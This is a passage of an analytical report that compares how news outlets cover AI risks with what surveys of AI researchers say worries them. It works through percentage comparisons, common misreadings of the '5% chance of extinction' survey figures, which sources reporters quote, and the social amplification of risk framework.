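Saeri and colleagues also asked every panellist to choose the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. They could pick risks outside their expertise. This question is the closest match to the open question in the London survey. If panellists had picked at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk.

| Concern | Share of panellists |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
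| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Both groups ranked deliberate misuse first, with false information close behind. Misinformation was also the top concern in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and in the London team's list of harms. The researchers and risk specialists answered different questions in different years, so their agreement is better evidence than any single ranking.

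The percentages depend heavily on the type of question. Misinformation was the main worry in 8.8% of the open answers to the London team's survey, but 77% of that survey's respondents ticked it on a list. In AI Impacts' survey, 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. These figures don't show that concern about misinformation is either rare or nearly universal. A newspaper that compared the 77% with the 3.4% for existential risk would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two worries, because the figures come from different questions.

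The rankings differ most on concentration of power, which came second among the Delphi panel's concerns but thirteenth in the London survey, at 3.9%. This is partly because the Delphi category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, whereas the London survey had separate categories for inequality, profit motives and technology companies. Together with power concentration, these add up to at most 13%. Seeing a risk on a list may also remind people of it, and specialists in governance have more reason than most computer scientists to think about who holds power.

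Jobs ranked fourth among concerns in the London survey but weren't in the Delphi panel's top five. The two groups may really differ, or the panel may have ranked jobs lower because it chose a period ending in 2030, which leaves less time for mass unemployment.

### Catastrophic risks in 2026

Dangerous capabilities and weapons rank high in a Delphi study published in June 2026, while existential risk came sixteenth in a survey from 2024. The Delphi panel answered in 2025, consisted of risk specialists and chose from a list on which several items described mass harm. Any of these differences could have moved catastrophe up the ranking, so the two results don't show that researchers have become much more afraid of it. The newest published AI Impacts survey also dates from 2024.

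There are signs that concern has grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle interprets this as evidence that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That seems reasonable, but support for a slowdown doesn't show which risks worry researchers most. A researcher could want one because of unemployment or the concentration of power, and someone who wrote "misinformation" in the London team's survey in 2024 could already have wanted one.

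In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI, so some people inside these companies also fear losing control. But they signed a text that already named the danger, and the statement doesn't report how many colleagues read it and declined.

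## Putting news and surveys on one scale

The news counts and the researcher surveys use different categories of AI danger, and those categories add up to different totals, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. People who study news about death have an easier task because they can compare the coverage with the number of deaths.

### Newspapers and causes of death

Combs and Slovic published the classic comparison of this kind in 1979. They read alternate months of two newspapers over a year, the *Register-Guard* (Eugene, Oregon) and the *Standard-Times* (New Bedford, Massachusetts). They counted the articles about 41 causes of death and the deaths those articles reported, then compared both counts with national mortality figures. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed about 16 times as many Americans as accidents, but the newspapers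 ran three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Stomach cancer killed five times as many people as homicide, yet the two newspapers reported one death from stomach cancer and 486 from homicide.

The newspapers served towns on opposite coasts, but the correlations between their counts were at least 0.94, so one editor's taste can't explain the pattern. Students and members of the League of Women Voters had also estimated how often each cause kills, and their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. Slovic and colleagues caution that the newspapers may have shaped these beliefs or followed them.

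Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) repeats the exercise for 15 causes of American deaths in 2023 and their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It converts deaths and mentions into percentages of their respective totals. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The three outlets had very similar priorities despite their different politics.

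A longer study by Calvin Isch covered 823,406 American articles from 1999 to 2020. It found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*.

Even official death statistics are hard to sort into categories. Our World in Data had to correct its figures three days after publication because it had counted drug overdoses twice, once as their own category and once as accidents. It also doesn't think coverage should match deaths exactly, since a newspaper that constantly wrote about heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business.

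### Replacing the death statistics

Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe, because there are no deaths to count. Records of smaller AI harms don't solve the problem either. Allaham and colleagues point out that many entries in the AI Incident Database come from newspaper articles, so comparing news coverage with the database would partly compare the news with itself.

Combs and Slovic compared newspaper coverage with death statistics. Surveys of researchers are the usual substitute for such statistics on AI risk. They can show whether journalists and researchers pay attention to the same risks but, like news coverage, they reflect opinions rather than recorded outcomes.

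### A worked comparison

The comparison below is an original calculation from two published tables, and neither research team has checked it. It compares each AI risk's share of American news coverage with its share of researchers' worries. The survey figures come from the London team's question about what one thing worried researchers most, which they answered in June and July 2024. The news figures count American articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that reported some harm from AI.

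The news count already uses the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Comparing the survey with it means assigning each of the survey's 50 published categories to one of those domains. The numbers are percentages of answers.

| Domain | Worries assigned to it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Jobs 7.1, regulation 4.0, power concentration 3.9, inequality 3.8, profit motives 3.2, technology companies 2.1, speed 1.6, energy 1.4, environment 1.3, training data 1.1, creativity 1.0, costs 0.6, geopolitics 0.2, participation 0.1 | 31.4 |
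| Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious use 10.6, misuse 9.9, manipulation 1.9, fraud 0.9 | 23.3 |
| Safety, failures and limitations | Performance 4.0, alignment and control 4.0, black box 3.8, existential risk 3.4, advanced AI 2.0, safety 1.6, expert understanding 1.6, transparency 0.6, data contamination 0.3 | 21.3 |
| Human-computer interaction | Overuse 3.3, uncritical use 3.0, deskilling 2.3, lack of human oversight 1.9, disempowerment 1.0, treating AI as human 0.5 | 12.0 |
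| Misinformation | Misinformation 8.8, low-quality AI content 1.1, inability to tell AI from humans 0.7 | 10.6 |
| Privacy and security | Privacy 4.0, security 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Bias 4.5 | 4.5 |
| No domain | Public understanding 5.4, general effects on society 5.2, hype 5.1, irresponsibility 3.0, ethics 2.4, general concerns 1.7, no meaningful answer 1.5, no worries 1.4, slowing progress 1.0, research ecosystem 0.9, specific applications 0.7 | 28.3 |

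The seven domains add up to 108.3 rather than 100 because an answer could belong to up to three categories. Dividing each domain's total by 108.3 makes the totals add up to 100%. Bias, for example, becomes 4.5 / 108.3 = 4.2%.

The American article counts have to be converted to shares in the same way. The seven domains have 12,128 mentions in total, counting each domain once per article. Discrimination and toxicity appears in 1,616 articles, so its share is 1,616 / 12,128 = 13.3%. A positive difference in the next table means that a domain's share is larger in the news than among researchers.

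| Domain | News | Researchers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 13.3% | 4.2% | +9.2 |
| Privacy and security | 9.5% | 4.8% | +4.7 |
| Misinformation | 12.9% | 9.8% | +3.1 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 20.5% | 21.5% | −1.0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 24.6% | 29.0% | −4.4 |
| Human-computer interaction | 6.0% | 11.1% | −5.1 |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 13.2% | 19.7% | −6.4 |

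News coverage and researchers both give the most attention to socioeconomic harm, followed by misuse. News coverage gives more attention than researchers do to discrimination and privacy, and less to safety and people's dependence on AI. Safety, which includes most fears of losing control of AI, is the most neglected domain in the news by this measure, the opposite of what critics of doom coverage would expect.

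### Changing the doubtful assignments

Several of the assignments could reasonably have gone another way:

- **Misuse.** O’Donovan and colleagues define it as incorrect or inappropriate use. That could mean carelessness, which the Repository puts under human-computer interaction.
- **Regulation.** The Repository has a category for governance failure, but the survey's category also includes people who fear too much regulation. The alternative leaves it out.
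- **Disempowerment.** The Repository puts loss of human agency under human-computer interaction. The survey's example, about humans losing power as AI becomes more capable, could equally belong under safety.
- **Misinformation.** The Repository's domain covers accidental falsehoods, while the survey's example describes fake news and videos that people make to influence voters. That would be misuse.
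- **Performance.** The survey's example is AI that confidently gives wrong information, which could count as misinformation.
- **Hype and public understanding.** Neither has a domain, but the Repository mentions inappropriate expectations of AI under human-computer interaction.
- **General effects on society and irresponsibility.** Both could go under socioeconomic harm.

Each row below makes one of these changes and recalculates all seven differences. The column headings are short forms of the domain names.

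| Change | Discrimination | Privacy | Misinformation | Misuse | Socioeconomic | Human-computer | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9.2 | +4.7 | +3.1 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −5.1 | −6.4 |
| Misuse to human-computer | +9.2 | +4.7 | +3.1 | +8.1 | −4.4 | −14.2 | −6.4 |
| Regulation left out | +9.0 | +4.5 | +2.7 | −1.9 | −1.7 | −5.5 | −7.2 |
| Disempowerment to safety | +9.2 | +4.7 | +3.1 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −4.1 | −7.4 |
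| Misinformation to misuse | +9.2 | +4.7 | +11.2 | −9.2 | −4.4 | −5.1 | −6.4 |
| Performance to misinformation | +9.2 | +4.7 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −5.1 | −2.7 |
| Hype and public understanding to human-computer | +9.5 | +5.1 | +3.9 | +0.9 | −1.8 | −12.9 | −4.7 |
| General effects and irresponsibility to socioeconomic | +9.5 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −9.4 | −4.3 | −5.1 |

The differences for misinformation and misuse change direction, so neither is reliable enough to cite. Much of this inconsistency comes from the boundary between the two domains. Together, they account for nearly equal shares of the news (33%) and the worries (31%).

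The other five differences keep their direction in every row, but two of them are sensitive to combined changes. Making the last three changes together shrinks the safety difference to 0.4 points. Leaving out regulation and moving hype and public understanding turns the socioeconomic difference slightly positive. Only the differences for discrimination, privacy and human-computer interaction seem robust to reasonable disagreements about categories.

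The Delphi panel offers a partial check, because Saeri and colleagues had panellists choose directly from the Repository's 24 risks. If every panellist chose three, two of the three misuse risks (weapons and cyberattacks, and disinformation) together received 16% of all choices. The third, fraud, ranked too low to add more than 7 points. Misuse therefore received between 16% and 24% of the panel's choices, a range that includes its 20.5% share in American news.

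### Traps in the comparison

The three remaining differences could have causes other than a real difference in priorities. The most important is that an article can report several harms, while the survey asked for one worry. Suppose every researcher considers privacy the third most serious problem with AI. None would name it as their greatest worry, but an article listing their top three problems would include it. The survey results suggest that something like this happened. Only 4.0% of answers named privacy, but 65% of researchers ticked the use of personal data without consent when they saw it on a list. The privacy difference may therefore come entirely from how the question was asked.

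The same effect could explain part of the discrimination difference, but it can't explain why human-computer interaction gets a larger share from researchers than from the news, because asking for a single greatest worry should lower the share of a secondary concern. The Delphi panel also ranked overreliance on AI eighth among its 24 concerns. However, GPT-4o identified human-computer interaction less accurately than any other domain in the news, with an F1 score of 0.76, so that news figure is less certain than the others.

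Double counting affects the safety domain most, because one answer about a runaway superintelligence could count in three of its categories, while an article with the same prediction would count once. If all the answers about existential risk and advanced AI also counted as alignment and control, removing the duplicates would cut the safety difference from 6.4 points to 2.2.

The two sides also define some domains differently. The Repository combines discrimination with toxic content, such as hate speech and material showing child abuse. The survey has no category for toxic content, so researchers' concerns about it must have been counted under another heading, such as malicious use. This makes the discrimination difference look larger than it would if both sides counted only bias.

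News also tends to report events, while the survey asked about fears. When a facial recognition error leads to the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman, a reporter has a name, a date and a police force to question. There is much less to report when millions of people slowly lose the habit of checking what a chatbot tells them, though a researcher can worry about that just as easily. A low share of coverage therefore doesn't mean that editors judged a risk to be minor.

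The samples also differ in geography. Only 25% of the researchers who gave a country worked in the United States, and the rest came from 91 other countries. However, using the articles from all six countries in the news study changes none of the differences between news and survey by more than 1.3 points. The survey sample was also 81% male, and 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of men. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, about 6% would have named bias, and the discrimination difference would fall from 9.2 points to 7.9.

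That difference still looks real after these adjustments, though it is probably smaller than the table suggests. It doesn't show whether discrimination gets too much coverage, because a harm can deserve attention even if no one fears it most.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The two best-known survey results measure different things, though they seem to conflict. AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability that researchers gave for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The London survey's 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry, so the same person could contribute to both figures.

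A hypothetical researcher, Dr Marchetti, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, with most of that risk after 2070, and the chance that criminals and governments will use AI to do serious harm within ten years at 90%. Asked for the greatest worry, Dr Marchetti thinks about the coming decade and writes "people using it to hurt others". If a thousand researchers held the same views and answered the same way, their median estimate of extinction risk would be 5% in the first survey, and 0% of them would name existential risk as their greatest worry in the second.

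The reverse is also possible. If 34 out of 1,000 researchers feared extinction above everything else and the rest thought it impossible, the London figure would be 3.4% and the median probability would be zero, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

Dr Marchetti's answers depend on what "worry" means. Someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first, even at a 5% chance. Respondents to the London question had to decide for themselves whether to consider likelihood, severity or nearness. Saeri and colleagues found that these criteria can produce very different rankings even within one panel. Overreliance was the eighth most common concern but ranked only twentieth for severity.

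### Extinction, likelihood and tone

The worked comparison can't show whether the news gives extinction too much attention, because the safety domain also includes faulty software and unexplained decisions. A 27-country study by the same news researchers counted existential risk separately and found it in 7.24% of articles about harm, or about 5.7% after correcting for the model's errors.

Among researchers, 3.4% of answers named existential risk, two to four percentage points below the news share. But adding answers about alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment raises the researchers' share to between 4.0% and 10.4%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. At 10.4%, it would be three to five points above the news share. So the salience gap for extinction was probably no more than about five points in freely available English-language news up to October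 2024, but it is unknown whether the news share or the researchers' share was higher.

No one has yet tested the claim that the news makes extinction sound more likely than researchers think it is. The surveys report researchers' probabilities, but none of the news studies described so far recorded the probabilities that articles quote. To measure any gap, coders would have to note each figure, the event it refers to, the deadline and the person who gave it. They would also need a rule for articles that call extinction "a real possibility" without giving a number.

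Tone has the opposite problem, because there are too many measurements and they disagree. In the London survey, 54% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 9% thought the reverse. CARMA's figures for 2025 were similar, with 57% of articles positive and 13% negative. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles were negative, which would make coverage much more negative than researchers' views. A study of headlines from 2024 and 2025 classified only 5% as negative. All three media studies scored the tone of the writing, whereas the survey asked researchers to weigh benefits against risks.

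Vicsek and colleagues' coding is a closer match because their coders judged whether benefits or costs dominated each article. Benefits dominated in 46% and costs in 37%, so the three American newspapers they studied put costs ahead of benefits about four times as often as researchers did. But the newest articles date from June 2022, two years before the London survey, and many of the costs the articles described came from AI that didn't work well enough.

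## Who speaks for researchers in the news, and how their surveys are reported

Most people don't read surveys of AI researchers. They learn what researchers think from the people reporters quote and from occasional news stories about a survey. Both can mislead, even when every quotation and number is accurate.

### Whom reporters quote

In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage by six British outlets for the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*. The study tied nearly 60% of articles to industry news. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

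The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the 33% as a share of articles, while Nielsen later gave it as a share of unique sources. These shares can differ widely. If every article quoted one person from a company and two from elsewhere, industry would supply a third of the sources but appear in all the articles. Counting unique sources also hides repetition, because Musk counts once however many reporters quote him.

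Academics made up about 17% of the sources, according to the Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. As Ryazanov and colleagues summarise it, the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space over 30 years of American and British coverage, and only 6% of the experts were women. Ryazanov and colleagues also describe Nguyen and Hekman's finding that one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets, so his contacts can noticeably affect which researchers readers hear from.

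Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found an even larger role for industry in *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024, where 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations, which include most campaign groups, supplied only 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat noticed that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The two studies cover different countries and count sources differently, so the 67% doesn't show that industry's share has doubled since 2018.

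Vicsek et al. (2026) linked favourable coverage to quoting only people with a stake in the product, but the articles they studied date from 2021 and 2022. Evidence on newer coverage is less direct. CARMA's analysis of 12,000 articles for 2025 counted companies rather than speakers, and found that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Articles can cover a company without quoting its staff, so these figures only suggest whose views readers were likely to see.

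None of these studies separates AI researchers from everyone else. "Industry" includes chief executives as well as scientists who publish papers, and "academia" includes people who study AI's effects on society. In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than academics to say the public worries too much about AI, and almost none named environmental damage as their greatest worry. But Karanam reports that about 3% of each group named existential risk. Quoting too many company researchers could make the field look less concerned about the environment without changing how worried it looks about extinction. Quoting the same few famous people probably distorts coverage more.

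### Accurate quotations, misleading spread

The day after Coxon's resignation post, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected well-known estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy had put it at 99.99%, Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but thought such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

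If LeCun's estimate counts as 0% and the two ranges count as their midpoints, the five estimates in the Axios article have a median of 17.5% and a mean of 30.5%. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The article's median is three and a half times the survey's, though Axios misquoted nobody. The comparison is rough because the survey and the article are three years apart and, as Axios notes, "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

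Hinton's estimate isn't unusual, since 47% of the surveyed researchers gave at least 10%. But LeCun is the only one of the five who could represent the 53% who gave less.

Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Quoting one person from each extreme hides this, because readers would reasonably conclude that the field consists of two camps, one expecting disaster and the other dismissing it. Someone with mixed views is less dramatic to quote but closer to the norm.

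Confidence may also help people get into the news. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. They say their survey supports this, although they didn't measure how certain AI's public figures are. Hinton, at least, has acknowledged his uncertainty, telling CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios printed that remark, but a shorter article could easily include his 10% to 20% estimate without the caveat.

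### The "5% chance" stories

Reporting on a survey should avoid these problems, because a survey covers thousands of opinions. But Scientific American observed that when AI Impacts published its 2023 survey results in January 2024, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

That number came from two separate results. The median answer to the main question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%. On another question, which assumed that machines will one day outperform people at every task, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of *at least* 5%.

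Several outlets left out the words "at least" when reporting researchers' estimates of the risk. Business Insider India's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) reported that almost 58% of researchers put the threat at about 5%. Fox 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) had an accurate headline but made the same mistake in the text. In fact, about two-thirds of that group, or 38% of all respondents, gave 10% or more. Only about 20% of respondents gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%.

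Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* made another error by saying that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". This implies that the other 42% thought it couldn't, when they had only given it a probability below 5%. At least 64% must have considered an extremely bad outcome possible, because that many gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

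The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) did better by keeping "5% or greater" and noting that the answers assumed AI more capable than people.

IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but it was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high. IT Brew (2024) wrote of an "average estimate of 5%". This is defensible because a median is a kind of average, but most readers will assume it refers to the mean.

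A worse mistake is to report the median as a share of people, so that "the median researcher gives a 5% chance" becomes "5% of researchers expect disaster". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warned against this when discussing the 2022 survey, in which nearly half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If that counts as expecting disaster, the mistaken version understates the share nearly tenfold. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the 5% figure could happen to be about right. In 2023 only one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, so at most about 10% can have put the chance above 50%.

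Grace and colleagues also made a small error in describing their results. They write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, but their chart counts everyone who gave 10% or higher. Since people like round numbers, many respondents may have answered exactly 10%.

Even a correct figure can sound reassuring or frightening. Business Insider India's headline put "only" before the 5%, while the Washington Examiner called the chance "non-trivial". IT Brew first expressed relief, then asked whether 5% was good or bad.

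### "Most worried" and "worried"

In the London survey, 3% of answers named existential risk as the one thing that worried researchers most. The subheading of Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) correctly states that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their top concern. The headline leaves out the ranking, which implies that 97% of researchers don't worry about existential risk at all.

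Karanam, a member of the survey team, did something similar. She writes in her article that 3% were "most worried" about existential risk, but its title is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by "Our survey suggests not". Someone who read only the title could write the blog's headline without meaning to mislead.

Nobody can calculate the exact size of this error, because the survey had no question about whether researchers worried about extinction at all. AI Impacts' results allow a rough estimate. In 2023, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If that counts as worrying, the share who worried was about 19 times the share in the headline. About 10% gave it at least a 25% chance, and by that stricter standard the headline is too low by a factor of about three.

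### A forecast of a vote

The people who run a survey can also misreport it. In its first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore the share of votes that the average expert expected the rapid scenario to receive, not the probability that it would happen.

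The two can differ a lot. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is:

(chance of rapid progress × share who choose "rapid" if it happens) + (chance of anything else × share who choose "rapid" anyway)

These two invented forecasters disagree about the future but give the same answer:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 30% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 65% |
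| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 5% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

The original report would have put the probability of rapid progress at more than twice what forecaster A believed, but lower than what forecaster B believed. The answers alone don't show which error was more common, and some panellists probably misread the question. At least one has said that he gave his own probability instead of predicting the vote.

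The institute asked such an awkward question because people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", but it can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts against them. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The distinction still matters for combining the panel's separate 2026 estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. That requires a probability of rapid progress, which the 23% doesn't provide.

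### Checking a story about a survey

The first thing to check is who answered. Intelligibberish called the London respondents "the people actually building the systems", but most of them worked at universities or research organisations. The term "AI experts" is even vaguer and can include economists and policy staff.

The exact wording of the question matters just as much. Readers can look for words such as "most", conditions such as "if machines outperform people at every task", and answers that the story has merged. For example, "extinction or disempowerment" often becomes "extinction" because it fits better in a headline.

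News stories should also make clear whether each percentage is a probability or a share of people. An accurate sentence about a median usually needs both, as in Scientific American's statement that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If a story gives only the 5%, readers have to look elsewhere to learn that half of respondents gave that figure or higher.

Finally, a story can appear long after researchers answered the survey. Tech Brew reported in April 2025 that the London survey was from the previous summer, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Intelligibberish covered the same survey a year later without saying when researchers had answered it.

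These checks are also useful when comparing surveys. In the survey that Sandle described in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster progress. These results don't show that support for a slowdown rose from a third to more than half, because the questions differed. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which speed of AI progress in general would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and didn't offer stopping as an answer. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical AI and a halt to the largest models could have chosen "faster" in 2023 and "stop" in 2026 without changing their mind.

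## Explaining the gaps by the social amplification of risk

The social amplification of risk framework tries to explain why one warning about AI fills the news for weeks while a very similar one passes almost unnoticed, and why reporters rarely cover some of researchers' worries. It grew out of research on hazards such as nuclear power and toxic waste. Reporters' choice of sources and their mistakes with survey figures can make researchers look more or less worried than they are, but they don't explain either pattern.

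### From hazard to ripple

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes provoke enormous public reactions. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released will probably kill nobody, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

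They describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A hazard produces an event, such as an accident, a leak or a worrying discovery.
2. The event sends out signals, which people pick up from their own experience or, for many hazards, only from others.
3. "Stations" receive the signals and pass them on. They include scientists, regulators, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders and friends.
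4. Each station strengthens some signals and weakens others. It leaves out part of the information, draws conclusions from the rest and attaches values to it.
5. People and institutions respond by accepting the risk, ignoring it or acting against it.
6. Their responses have secondary effects, such as lost sales, new laws or distrust of a whole industry. These can send out new signals and start the process again.

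The authors compare secondary effects to ripples in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it.

Attenuation is the weakening of signals about a hazard, so that people respond to it less than its known dangers would suggest. The paper's examples include smoking, radon gas in houses and driving without a seat belt. Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could pay full attention to every risk.

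According to the framework, four features of the information can increase amplification:

- **Volume.** Repeated stories draw attention to one hazard and away from others, whether or not they are accurate.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people doubt that anyone understands the danger.
- **Drama.** During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.
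- **Symbolic meaning.** Nuclear energy brings mushroom clouds to mind, and AI has the killer robots of science fiction.

People also respond to what an event seems to reveal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse will follow. Kasperson and colleagues list several events that send an especially strong signal. One, which they listed 38 years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, is the resignation of company officials "in conscience", which the public takes as a sign that managers are hiding the risks and can't be trusted.

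### Applications to AI in South Korea and China

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used the framework to study South Korea. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI from 115 outlets, published on the web portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 reader comments, up to ten of the most-liked from each article. They then used software to group the article sentences and the comments by topic.

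The six largest news topics were all about business and technology, such as semiconductor companies and share prices. The three largest topics in the comments were short selling, smartphones and internet companies, though together they accounted for less than a fifth of the comments analysed. To find the risks in this material, Kim and Jung compared the wording of each topic with definitions of 22 risks of generative AI. They used cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the software represents two texts as nearly the same and close to 0 when it finds them unrelated. These were the highest scores:

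| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of sensitive data (0.482) |

Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified risks but had limited influence, since readers' comments often ignored the topics that the news emphasised. Their claim about limited influence is more convincing than their claim about amplification. A high score only means that a topic's vocabulary resembles a definition, so articles praising a company's cybersecurity could score as high as articles about a disastrous hack. The study also has no earlier period for comparison, and Kim and Jung admit that they lacked a fully objective measure of amplification.

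Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives news articles an average similarity of 0.280 across all topics. But the highest average it lists for an individual risk is 0.294 and the next is 0.257, so the average of all 22 risks can't be above 0.26.

Extinction isn't among the 22 risks. When one reader compared ChatGPT to the film *Terminator* and imagined machines keeping humans as servants, the software classified the comment under cryptocurrency losses.

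In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. Users who perceived more hallucination tended to perceive more media hype. Those who perceived more hype saw AI as riskier and were more willing to share information about it, but were no more likely to check that information. They found no such direct link for users' opinion of how well the government was managing AI.

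These are associations between people's perceptions. Someone who already distrusts AI may notice more errors and also find the news more sensational, even if the news hasn't changed. Neither study compares coverage with what AI researchers believe, so neither can show that amplification caused the gap between them.

### How to detect amplification in news data

In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) looked for unusual bursts of coverage in 271,854 articles from 17 American outlets, published between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article had to contain the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "harm" or "threat". This let the team compare all kinds of hazards instead of choosing one in advance. Software found the main topics, and the researchers combined 32 of them into seven categories, including health, business and technology.

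For each category, they removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends from the daily number of articles, so that a normal flu season wouldn't look like an event. A statistical test then flagged 237 days with abnormally heavy coverage. To qualify as a signal event, a story needed at least two such days within 30 days, with at least 15 articles on each. The researchers read the articles to check that they covered the same event.

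Only 14 events in two decades qualified as signal events, including Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, but not the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Coverage of an event lasted 40 days on average, with a range of 2 to 169 days. The only signal event in technology was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

The team also found attenuation. As COVID-19 took over the news, opioids and women's health received less coverage, an effect the team calls "crowding out". Critics of extinction stories say that something similar happens with AI. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. To test this, someone could count articles about existing harms in the weeks when extinction stories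 surged. The number of those articles would have to fall, not just their share of coverage, because a surge in any subject reduces the share of every other.

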